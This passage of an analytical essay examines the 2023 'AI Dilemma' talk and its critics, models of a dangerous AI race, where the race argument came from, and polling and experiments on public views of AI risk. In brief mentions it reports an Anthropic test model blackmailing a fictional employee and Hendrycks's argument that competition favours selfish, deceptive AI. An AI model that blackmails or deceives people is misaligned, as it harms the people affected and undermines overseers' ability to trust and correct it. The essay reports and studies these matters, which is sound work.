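The talk's aeroplane comparison was more misleading than its percentage because it made a poll of opinions seem as reliable as a safety inspection. Giansiracusa (2023), an academic who agreed with some of the *New York Times* essay, objected that engineers who assess an aircraft can rely on physics and extensive data, while estimates of AI doom are "just made-up numbers".

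Harris also left out the words about "disempowerment". Grace concedes that "extinction" can mislead as shorthand for the whole question, since some respondents seem to have had other disasters in mind. Harris did not tell his audience how hopeful many AI researchers are, either. In 2023, 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and 55 per cent said that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

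The talk could have said, accurately, that about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of a catastrophe of this size at 10% or more, and that nobody knows how to calculate the true figure. That would still have been alarming. People inside the industry also remain worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described Anthropic insiders warning publicly that AI could end humanity this decade.

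### The senator and the chemistry

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. He added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo's copy of the post is dated 27 March 2023, three days after the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast.

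The timing and wording of Murphy's claim, which is close to Harris's line about chemistry in the talk, suggest that he got the idea from Harris. A source "with close knowledge of the situation" told The Daily Beast that Murphy was relying on a presentation by Harris and Raskin (*This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*). The source is anonymous, so the link is very likely but not certain.

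Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that his description of ChatGPT was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), she explained that ChatGPT has no agent inside it that decides to study anything. She added that its makers train it to build a statistical model of a vast body of text, much of it about chemistry, so it is wrong to say that chemistry was never built in. Twitter users later attached a correction to Murphy's post, which Vice quotes in *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't Decide to Do Anything*.

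Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand, and that experts were mocking politicians' vocabulary to bully them out of regulating technology. Mitchell, who regretted her tone but stood by her point, found the accusation strange because she and many of his other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that he did.

She was right about "decided", but "every sentence" was too strong. ChatGPT picked up chemistry while learning to predict text. No engineer wrote rules of chemistry into it or set out to teach it the subject, and its makers had to test it to find out how much it could do. The Daily Beast made the opposite error. It compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone and concluded that it could not really teach itself anything. But predicting the next line of a worked chemistry problem can require working out the answer, and a system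 trained on enough of these problems may learn to do so.

Harris could have said all this accurately and still worried his audience. His version also weakened his argument that companies under competitive pressure release products they do not understand, because a story about a machine that taught itself leaves out the company. Mitchell quoted a statement by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper critical of language models, that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". That statement is closer to Harris's argument about competition than his chemistry anecdote was.

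Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an "organized campaign of fear-mongering" that drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. He cited an automated system behind tax audits, under which the authorities audited Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones. He said he did not know who was running the campaign, but mentioned deepfake demonstrations in Washington and San Francisco and opinion pieces in the *New York Times*.

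Harris and Raskin fit the description, since they had given presentations in both cities and had just published such a piece. There is no evidence that they meant to distract anyone, and the legal liability they asked for would cover present harms as well as future ones. But Venkatasubramanian had a point about attention, because a senator with more than a million followers had focused on a decision that a chatbot never made.

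A similar dispute arose over *The AI Doc*. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade says that an Anthropic model which blackmailed a fictional employee "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result.

### The last human election

In the talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that "2024 will be the last human election" because from then on "whoever has the greater compute power will win". In the passages Sifry quotes, they described AI that writes campaign messages, tests them on the whole population and runs bots that befriend voters over the next six years to persuade them. They also imagined China giving American TikTok users a filter that made them sound like Biden or Trump, until public debate became incoherent.

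Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Human candidates stood for Congress in November 2026 and human voters chose between them. A more generous reading, that humans would still stand and vote but machines would settle the result, is much harder to test. Computing power costs money, and the better-funded side often wins anyway, so it is unclear how to distinguish an election won by computing power from an ordinary one. Harris and Raskin offered no test. Their six-year timeline for the friendly bots runs until 2029, and the first presidential election after 2024 is not until 2028.

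The talk's narrower warning about imitation soon came true. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Sifry had granted that cloned voices would help swindlers and that security managers needed to prepare, but he objected to Raskin's claim that 2023 would be the year in which "all content-based verification breaks". He thought a little hyperbole could be effective but could also go too far.

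Sifry's best criticism was about history. Harris and Raskin had held up the nuclear war film *The Day After* and the televised discussion that followed as a model for AI. Sifry pointed out that Americans had not needed a film to make them oppose the arms race. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze had already won votes in hundreds of places, and a million people had rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982. The discussion panel included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and other men who had helped run American nuclear policy, and Sifry called it "a whitewash". If he is right, Harris and Raskin drew the wrong lesson about how a race slows down, because they credited a broadcast when an organised movement had come first.

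### AI that makes stronger AI

Raskin's line that "AI makes stronger AI" has held up much better. His own examples showed that it was already true in a modest sense when he said it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding system AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used in training Gemini, the company's main AI model, 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. AI's share of the work has grown since then.

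The talk went further and called the result a "double exponential", a curve that gets steeper as each improvement speeds up the next. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a related argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Harris and Raskin presented runaway progress as settled, while the experts Harris cited on extinction considered it a serious possibility.

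### How much of this touches the race

Harris and Raskin replied to objections on 11 May 2023, in the Center for Humane Technology's episode *AI Myths and Misconceptions*. The episode's notes list five myths, none of which concerns the survey or the chemistry. They answered people who said AI was just a tool by arguing that ordinary tools cannot run by themselves, whereas anyone could give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan. This overstated GPT-4's abilities, since its plans often failed, but it fairly describes the AI agents that followed.

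In their last answer, Harris and Raskin told people who feared only criminals and other bad actors that the biggest danger came from normal uses of AI, which would speed up processes that already harm societies and the planet. They described AI as landing in "the misaligned system of late stage capitalism". This is nearly the same argument Schmachtenberger makes, and the notes recommend his conversation with Boeree as further listening. The talk had barely touched on this argument two months earlier. Harris and Raskin responded to criticism by moving closer to the metacrisis view, without revisiting the disputed facts.

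None of these critics denied that AI companies were racing, and that claim does not depend on the facts they disputed. A company may feel forced to release a product early whether 5 or 50 per cent of researchers fear extinction, and however one describes the way a model acquires its knowledge of chemistry. Harris's evidence for the race was the speed of product releases. He told the podcast Technically Optimistic in 2023 that the race to deploy was "setting a clock rate for the industry" that left no time for safe decisions.

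Some critics of the talk also described AI development as a race. Sifry wrote of "the current race" to build more powerful systems, and thought its real danger lay in the next generation of weapons, which Harris and Raskin had not yet mentioned. Weiss-Blatt ended her 2026 review by warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "racing ahead" while Western filmmakers worried about doom. She meant a race between states, and she wants the West to take it more seriously rather than slow it down.

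The errors do more to weaken the other half of the talk's third rule, that a race without coordination "ends in tragedy". A race is a trap only if it leads to an outcome the competitors don't want, so Harris and Raskin needed evidence of harm. The extinction figure shows that many researchers are worried, but not that they have good reason to be, and the forecast about elections was too vague to be evidence. The fake voices and the Snapchat chatbot that encouraged a supposed 13-year-old were better evidence, though of smaller harms than the word "tragedy" suggests. Someone who distrusts the larger claims can therefore accept that the companies are racing and still doubt that the race will end badly.

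Murphy, at least, continued to make the argument without the anecdote. In a June 2025 essay, which Perrigo (2025) describes in *TIME100 AI 2025* as blistering, he now attributed the decisions to the leading AI companies, accusing them of being "in a race to deploy consumer-facing, job-killing AGI" to beat one another to the market.

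## Other sources of the race argument in 2023

Someone who accepts the race argument can still deny Harris, Boeree and Schmachtenberger much credit for it. Researchers at Oxford had modelled an AI race ten years earlier, and journalists were writing about an "AI arms race" weeks before the San Francisco talk. On this view, the metacrisis communicators popularised an existing idea.

### The race as a mathematical game

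*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared nine months before Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch, describes an AI race as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

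A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, this team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases lowering safety only adds a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

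With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. If all five had stayed fully safe, each would have had a 20 per cent chance of building a successful AI. In this multipolar trap, all five cut corners equally, so each still wins the race a fifth of the time, but its chance of building a successful AI falls to 8 per cent.

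The model's most surprising result concerns knowledge. For the same values of μ and *e*, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader cuts corners on safety if the second team is close behind. But extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Low enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust or merging teams.

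Boeree said that traps form more easily when players can't see what the others are doing. She was talking about hidden cheating, whereas the model is about hidden strength, so her popular version only seems to contradict it. A call for "transparency" between AI companies could mean revealing either one. Knowing that a rival has kept its safety promises may calm a race, but knowing that it has nearly caught up may speed the race up.

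Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at the same Oxford institute, extended the subject from mathematics to politics in *AI Governance* (2018). He cited the model and defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others. Competitors in such a race, he wrote, have strong incentives to trade away safety, transparency, accountability and even democracy, and will take less care than they should before they deploy a powerful system. He was less sure whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and pointed to a model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

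His list of catastrophic risks also includes much of what people associate with the metacrisis. One risk is "value erosion from competition", in which everyone must repeatedly choose between what they ultimately care about and staying competitive. Alexander had called this a bargain with Moloch. Another is "robust totalitarianism", in which surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons let rulers keep power permanently, much like Schmachtenberger's oppressive attractor. AI governance researchers therefore had both uncontrolled competition and tyranny on their agenda by 2018.

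### What the public heard

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists, but much of the public first heard about a race from the companies and the reporters who covered them. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, and Satya Nadella told the audience that a race was starting.

Later that month TIME magazine ran a cover story called "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything". The reporters, Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo, warned that safety research was falling behind as companies hurried to profit, and that the industry might repeat social media's mistake of putting growth first. These warnings make up a good part of the AI Dilemma argument, and TIME printed them before Harris and Raskin spoke in San Francisco.

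On 29 March, Bove (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that the technology giants were intent on winning the race even if it meant shrinking their AI ethics teams. Like Chow and Perrigo, he described a downside of the race, but neither article offered a general theory of why a company cannot stop alone.

The same day, news outlets were reporting on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) reports that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, helped lead the effort. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asks all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", a description that WGBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the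 out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) repeated for a general audience. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

The phrase "locked in" suggests a trap, but the letter does not explain what keeps the labs in the race. Its demands come closest to an explanation. It calls for a pause that is verifiable and includes "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly. These conditions make most sense if a lab that paused alone would fall behind, but the letter leaves readers to infer this.

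Many commentators on the letter argued about other issues. CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023), a review of press coverage, summarises the letter and its critics without mentioning a race. The linguist Emily Bender thought the letter was full of hype, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said it made real harms harder to tackle. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face came nearest to the race argument when she objected that a pause was impossible because research was already under way around the world. The review is only one newsletter, but it shows that a well-informed journalist could cover the controversy in mid-April and leave the race out.

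The letter also had to compete for attention with a more frightening article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which TIME published a day later. Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, expected that such a system, built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone on Earth. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that a Fox News correspondent then put this warning to the White House press secretary. Yudkowsky assumed that states compete, since he wanted international agreements to keep banned work from moving to another country, but the correspondent asked about death and didn't mention competition.

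Tegmark explained the race in detail in *Max Tegmark*, a podcast episode released on 13 April (Fridman, 2023). According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the interview, he described arms race dynamics among both companies and states. He said that building unsafe AI quickly "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", since an uncontrolled system would be bad for every country. He also used the name Moloch for these dynamics, which he said trap even people who understand them, because they still have no choice.

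The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, complained that Tegmark had passed over both political economy and ordinary economics in favour of folklore. Carrigan thought Tegmark sometimes used "Moloch" as just a synonym for capitalist competition, and at other times seemed to treat it as a real force that excused people's destructive motives. The complaint has some merit, since the name can hide who profits, as it could with Boeree's beauty filters. But "capitalism" would not have covered everything Tegmark meant. According to Summify's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary, he also applied the idea to nuclear war, and one side in the Cold War arms race was communist.

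Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, reached an even larger audience when he left Google. In the *New York Times* on 1 May, he said that Google had been careful about releasing its technology until Microsoft's new Bing threatened its core business, and that the companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop. He added that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could tell whether a company or country was working on AI in secret. Readers thus got a former Google employee's concrete account of how Microsoft's release had changed Google's behaviour, without any mention of Moloch or a theory of civilisation.

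The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories, who included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not mention a race, although three of them ran companies that were in it, and they did not suggest that the three dangers had a common cause.

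The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the race in two papers. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", from March 2023, he argued that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that hold back, and that competition will therefore select for AI systems that gain influence, including selfish and deceptive ones. In June he and two colleagues published "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which treats "AI race" as one of four main sources of danger. It is one of the fullest accounts of the race, but the Center's short statement, which doesn't mention a race, made the headlines.

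### Why the forums ignored Schmachtenberger

AI safety researchers hardly discussed Schmachtenberger's account of the race, which may suggest that it was not new to them. In January 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a community devoted to catastrophic risk had almost nothing to say about his work. The question received 11 answers.

Several people had not heard of the metacrisis, and some who looked it up wanted something to read but found mainly long videos. One commenter thought it bundled together ideas that the rationalist community already discussed under names such as Moloch and "inadequate equilibria". That commenter wanted specific problems matched with solutions that had measurable results, such as approval voting, which lets voters support several candidates. Others expected AI to cause a catastrophe sooner than the rest of the metacrisis would. Someone who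 worked on these subjects attributed the gap to temperament, saying that effective altruists tend to be optimists and people who study the metacrisis tend to be pessimists.

The most substantial objection was that the case for reform is circular, because reform requires working institutions and the diagnosis is that institutions do not work. The commenter who raised this preferred to find the institutions that still work and expand them. Another, who had studied a related movement called Game B, was 75 per cent confident that civilisations like the present one do not inherently destroy themselves, and 85 per cent confident that people already put plenty of resources into solving collective problems. These percentages are one person's judgement, but they show that the disagreement was about Schmachtenberger's larger claims. Hardly anyone in the discussion disputed that competition can trap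 people.

His defenders answered that tackling each danger separately creates a less obvious danger. Every dangerous technology may seem to need its own system of surveillance and control, until together these systems amount to tyranny. This is a serious argument, and the request for separate, measurable solutions does not answer it.

Forum members were friendlier to the people who repeated parts of his message. One member who shared the AI Dilemma talk thought it made AI risk easier for a general audience to understand than any other video they had watched. In *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, the thread about Boeree's talk, commenters mostly debated how her remedy would work. This audience saw Harris and Boeree as good explainers of a familiar problem, which roughly matches the sceptical view of them.

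Interest in Schmachtenberger grew a little later. One forum member wrote a dialogue in which a disheartened AI safety researcher points out that making three AI systems safe achieves nothing if the makers of a fourth don't try to make theirs safe. A reader sympathetic to metacrisis thinking replied that AI was now arriving too quickly for a change of culture to help. Another doubted that one solution to five problems was more likely to exist than five separate solutions, and advised the metacrisis writers to try mathematics instead of dialogues. A third said anarchists had been making the same case for years but called the enemy capitalism.

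The LessWrong essay that compares the metacrisis with AI governance makes the best case that Schmachtenberger has something to add. It concedes that both fields already study races and coordination failures, but it finds less work on how shocks spread, for instance when an AI-driven disruption in one system sets off failures in finance, transport and government that make one another worse. This point is stronger than the essay's call for equal attention to tyranny, because a researcher who studies only AI could easily miss such cascades, whereas Dafoe had already put totalitarianism first on his list of catastrophic risks.

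### Tracing the influence

The idea of a dangerous AI race did not originate in metacrisis circles, since Armstrong and colleagues had already described it in 2013. Schmachtenberger also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses such races, so some of what metacrisis communicators told the public in 2023 came from AI safety research.

The dates are less helpful for the events of 2023. The Future of Life Institute dated its letter two days before the Center for Humane Technology released the AI Dilemma as a podcast, so the podcast can't have inspired the letter's wording. But Harris and Raskin had been giving the talk privately for weeks, and Steve Wozniak, who introduced them in San Francisco, signed the letter. Even when one statement clearly came first, the person who made the second may never have heard it.

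Some shared words are better evidence of an argument's source than others. "Race" and "arms race" are almost no evidence, because anyone may use them. "Moloch" suggests that the source was Alexander or someone who had read him. Raskin's single use of "generator functions" is much stronger evidence, because the phrase is Schmachtenberger's. The Future of Life Institute's letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement contain no such phrase, but its absence is weaker evidence than a match would be, because Harris and Raskin also left out nearly all of Schmachtenberger's vocabulary.

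Many personal ties linked the two communities, giving people the opportunity to influence one another. Harris and Boeree appeared on stage together at Summit in May. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Boeree about Moloch six days before the date on its letter. Lex Fridman interviewed Schmachtenberger, Boeree and Tegmark within two years, and recalled on his podcast that he and Schmachtenberger had taken a long walk the day before they recorded. But the Future of Life Institute had also interviewed Dafoe about the dangers of an AI race when his research agenda was new. Tegmark's colleagues had thus heard the argument from a specialist well before 2023, so their letter can be explained without a friendship with someone in metacrisis circles.

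What people say about where they got an idea is usually the best evidence of its source, though they may forget a source or prefer to name a respectable one. The notes to Tegmark's interview with Fridman list Alexander's essay and no metacrisis source. The letter's references include Bostrom and Hendrycks, but a letter meant to persuade AI researchers would be very unlikely to cite a podcast. According to Summify, Tegmark also brought up the *New York Times* article that Harari had written with Harris and Raskin, when discussing social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. If the summary is right, he knew their argument and borrowed or at least repeated a part of it other than the race argument. Boeree's recommended reading in Hear This Idea includes both Hendrycks's March paper and her own conversation with Schmachtenberger, so she openly drew on both communities.

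Metacrisis communicators were neither the first nor the only people to make the claim about race structure, and the public would have heard about an AI race in 2023 without them. Tegmark, Hinton and Hendrycks also explained it, and there is no evidence that any of the three learned it from Schmachtenberger. The communicators' distinctive contribution was to connect the AI race to social media, the environment and other arms races as cases of one pattern, and for this they owed a good deal to Schmachtenberger.

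Searching dated transcripts could settle some of the open questions. If Harris was already describing a race that no single company can leave before he met Schmachtenberger, his years of work on social media would look like the more important source. A search might also show when Tegmark began to talk about Moloch and whether he mentioned Boeree at the time.

News archives could show how often journalists wrote about an "AI arms race" in each week from November 2022. The count would need to separate articles that only use the phrase from those that explain why a company can't stop, and leave out older articles about autonomous weapons. A jump in coverage at the end of March 2023 could still have had any of several causes, because GPT-4, the AI Dilemma podcast, Hendrycks's first paper, the open letter and Yudkowsky's article all came out between 14 and 29 March. Rarer phrases would be easier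 to trace. If reporters who had never mentioned Harris began to write about a "race to recklessness" or a "second contact" with AI, they probably got the words from him or Raskin, directly or indirectly.

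## What polls and experiments show about public understanding

Polls and experiments are better evidence of what readers took from news coverage than even a complete count of articles, which would show only what journalists wrote. But "public understanding" of AI risk can mean several things. People may be aware that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may be worried about AI, perhaps for quite different reasons. Or they may understand that competition pushes companies and states to move faster than they think safe, and that none can easily stop alone. Harris, Boeree and Schmachtenberger mainly wanted to explain this competition, but pollsters have measured public understanding of it least.

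Awareness, worry and understanding of the race argument each need a different kind of question. An open question, with no list of answers, is a good test of awareness because it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. Asking people how they feel measures worry. To find out whether they understand the race argument, a pollster would have to ask why companies don't slow down, or what the other companies would do if one did.

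### Awareness and worry since 2022

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, has used the same open question to ask Americans which three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of existential risk from AI, but "technology" is not enough. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results up to 2026.

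Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest useful series of polls on worry about AI. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (Dec) | 52% (Jul–Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
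| Name AI as a likely cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7% (Dec) | 12% (Apr) | 15% (Apr) | 24% (Dec) | 34% |

Worry rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly changed since. The December 2022 survey was conducted two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it is still a fair baseline because 37 per cent had given the same answer to a slightly different question in November 2021. Awareness, by contrast, rose by only 5 points between December 2022 and April 2023, the month after the Center for Humane Technology released the AI Dilemma, and by another 22 points after that.

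The awareness figures are rough. The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chance alone could produce much of a 5-point change in samples that small. It warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34 per cent figure means little by itself. But the overall rise is too large to be due to chance. The Observatory thinks faster progress in AI and news coverage of what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 may have caused the latest part of the rise.

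In the middle of 2023, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while only about one in eight of the Observatory's participants had thought of it as a way for humanity to end. Many people were evidently worried about something else, possibly jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71 per cent expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Although the national figure for concern has been steady, the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 42 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2026.

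Most Americans also think AI is moving too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Sixty-four per cent called the pace too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent called it too slow. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63 per cent. Neither poll includes a comparable result from before 2023, so they cannot show whether opinion has changed since then. A question about pace is more relevant to the race argument than a question about concern, but someone whose employer is replacing staff with software may think AI is moving too fast without having an opinion about what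 drives it.

### Questions about competition

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 85 per cent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way. This doesn't show that they consider the competition dangerous. Someone who thinks America must win whatever the consequences would agree as readily as Harris would, and 79 per cent of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

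Yet 80 per cent also wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9 per cent preferred the greatest possible speed. Given the size of the two majorities, at least 59 per cent of the sample must belong to both. They may not have noticed any tension between leading and slowing down, or they may believe, as Harris argued in San Francisco, that the United States can slow its releases and keep its lead. Gallup did not ask which they would give up if they had to choose.

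Other pollsters did put the choice to people, and caution won.

- Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter regulation in April 2026, even if China might then take the lead.
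- In a survey by JUST Capital, 72 per cent supported pausing or slowing AI so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. A third said that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, and 40 per cent said so of losing technological or military dominance.

The share of Americans who say US leadership in AI is important depends on where the pollster sets the threshold. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports 72 per cent, counting everyone who rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent call American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent call it somewhat important, which together come close to RAND's figure. So most Americans would like their country to lead, but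 fewer than half feel strongly about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the AP-NORC poll, where about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

Questions about companies produce similar majorities. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent want companies to take AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 per cent want them to go quickly and accept some mistakes. Respondents can choose "slowly" without considering whether companies are free to slow down.

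The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, from June 2026, reports that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent. The institute campaigns for AI safety and writes its own questions, but its result is credible because Gallup found nearly the same split. More surprisingly, voters preferred even a temporary ban on more powerful systems to having no rules, by 63 to 17 per cent.

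Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 per cent a year earlier but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust should have fallen after 2023 if the public had absorbed the argument that competition stops even well-meaning companies from being careful. However, this is only weak evidence that the argument didn't spread, because the question covers every business that uses AI, not just the few racing to build it.

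The question in these polls that comes closest to the idea of a trap is about who should write the rules. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 53 per cent wanted AI companies to work together on shared rules, 54 per cent wanted the government to make them, and only 16 per cent would let each company set its own. Shared rules would allow competitors to slow down together, but people who simply distrust companies would give the same answers.

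None of these polls included a question about what would happen if one leading company paused. A pollster could first ask people to explain in their own words why AI companies release products so quickly, then ask whether the paused company's rivals would pause too, carry on as before or speed up. People's ratings of their own knowledge are no substitute for such questions, because knowing how to get a good answer from a chatbot may be enough to make someone feel knowledgeable. In June 2026, 68 per cent of adults told Gallup that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent in 2025.

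### Experiments with articles, headlines and a talk

Polls taken months apart cannot isolate the effect of one talk or article, so some researchers have shown people media items and questioned them before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory did this first with 500 American and Dutch participants, who each read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than articles.

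In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven newer items, each on 50 Americans. The items included a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an article from The Economist and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Average estimates of the likelihood of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 points, and the largest rise followed Yudkowsky's article. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

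Neither round had a control group, and participants answered the same questions minutes apart. Someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone will naturally mention it when asked again about extinction, and may also guess what the researchers hope to see. The Observatory did not test how long the effects lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a stronger design. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. On a five-point scale, the existential risk headlines raised belief that AI could cause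 a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These effects are small, but participants had read only five short items.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, and the existential headlines did not consistently make them care less about immediate harms. This suggests that Suresh Venkatasubramanian was wrong, at least about public opinion, when he complained that frightening presentations draw attention away from the damage AI already does. But he was also talking about Washington, where a senator who holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another, and a survey of individuals can't show whether he was right about that.

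Of these tests, a lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026 most resembles the AI Dilemma in form. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 48. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Estimates changed most among people who had known little about the subject, by 12 points on average, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

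An audience that starts at 50 per cent is very different from the general public, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so the survey measured how dangerous they thought an unrestrained industry would be. It did not measure whether they expected anything to restrain the industry or knew why restraint is difficult.

None of these experiments tested the AI Dilemma or one of Boeree's Moloch videos, none reports asking people why companies race, and none followed participants after the session. Their results suggest that the AI Dilemma probably raised many newcomers' estimates of the danger by several points, at least for that evening. A proper but inexpensive test would randomly assign people to the AI Dilemma or to an equally long talk about AI that leaves out competition, then ask both groups a month later what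 would happen if one company stopped.

### What readers and viewers came across

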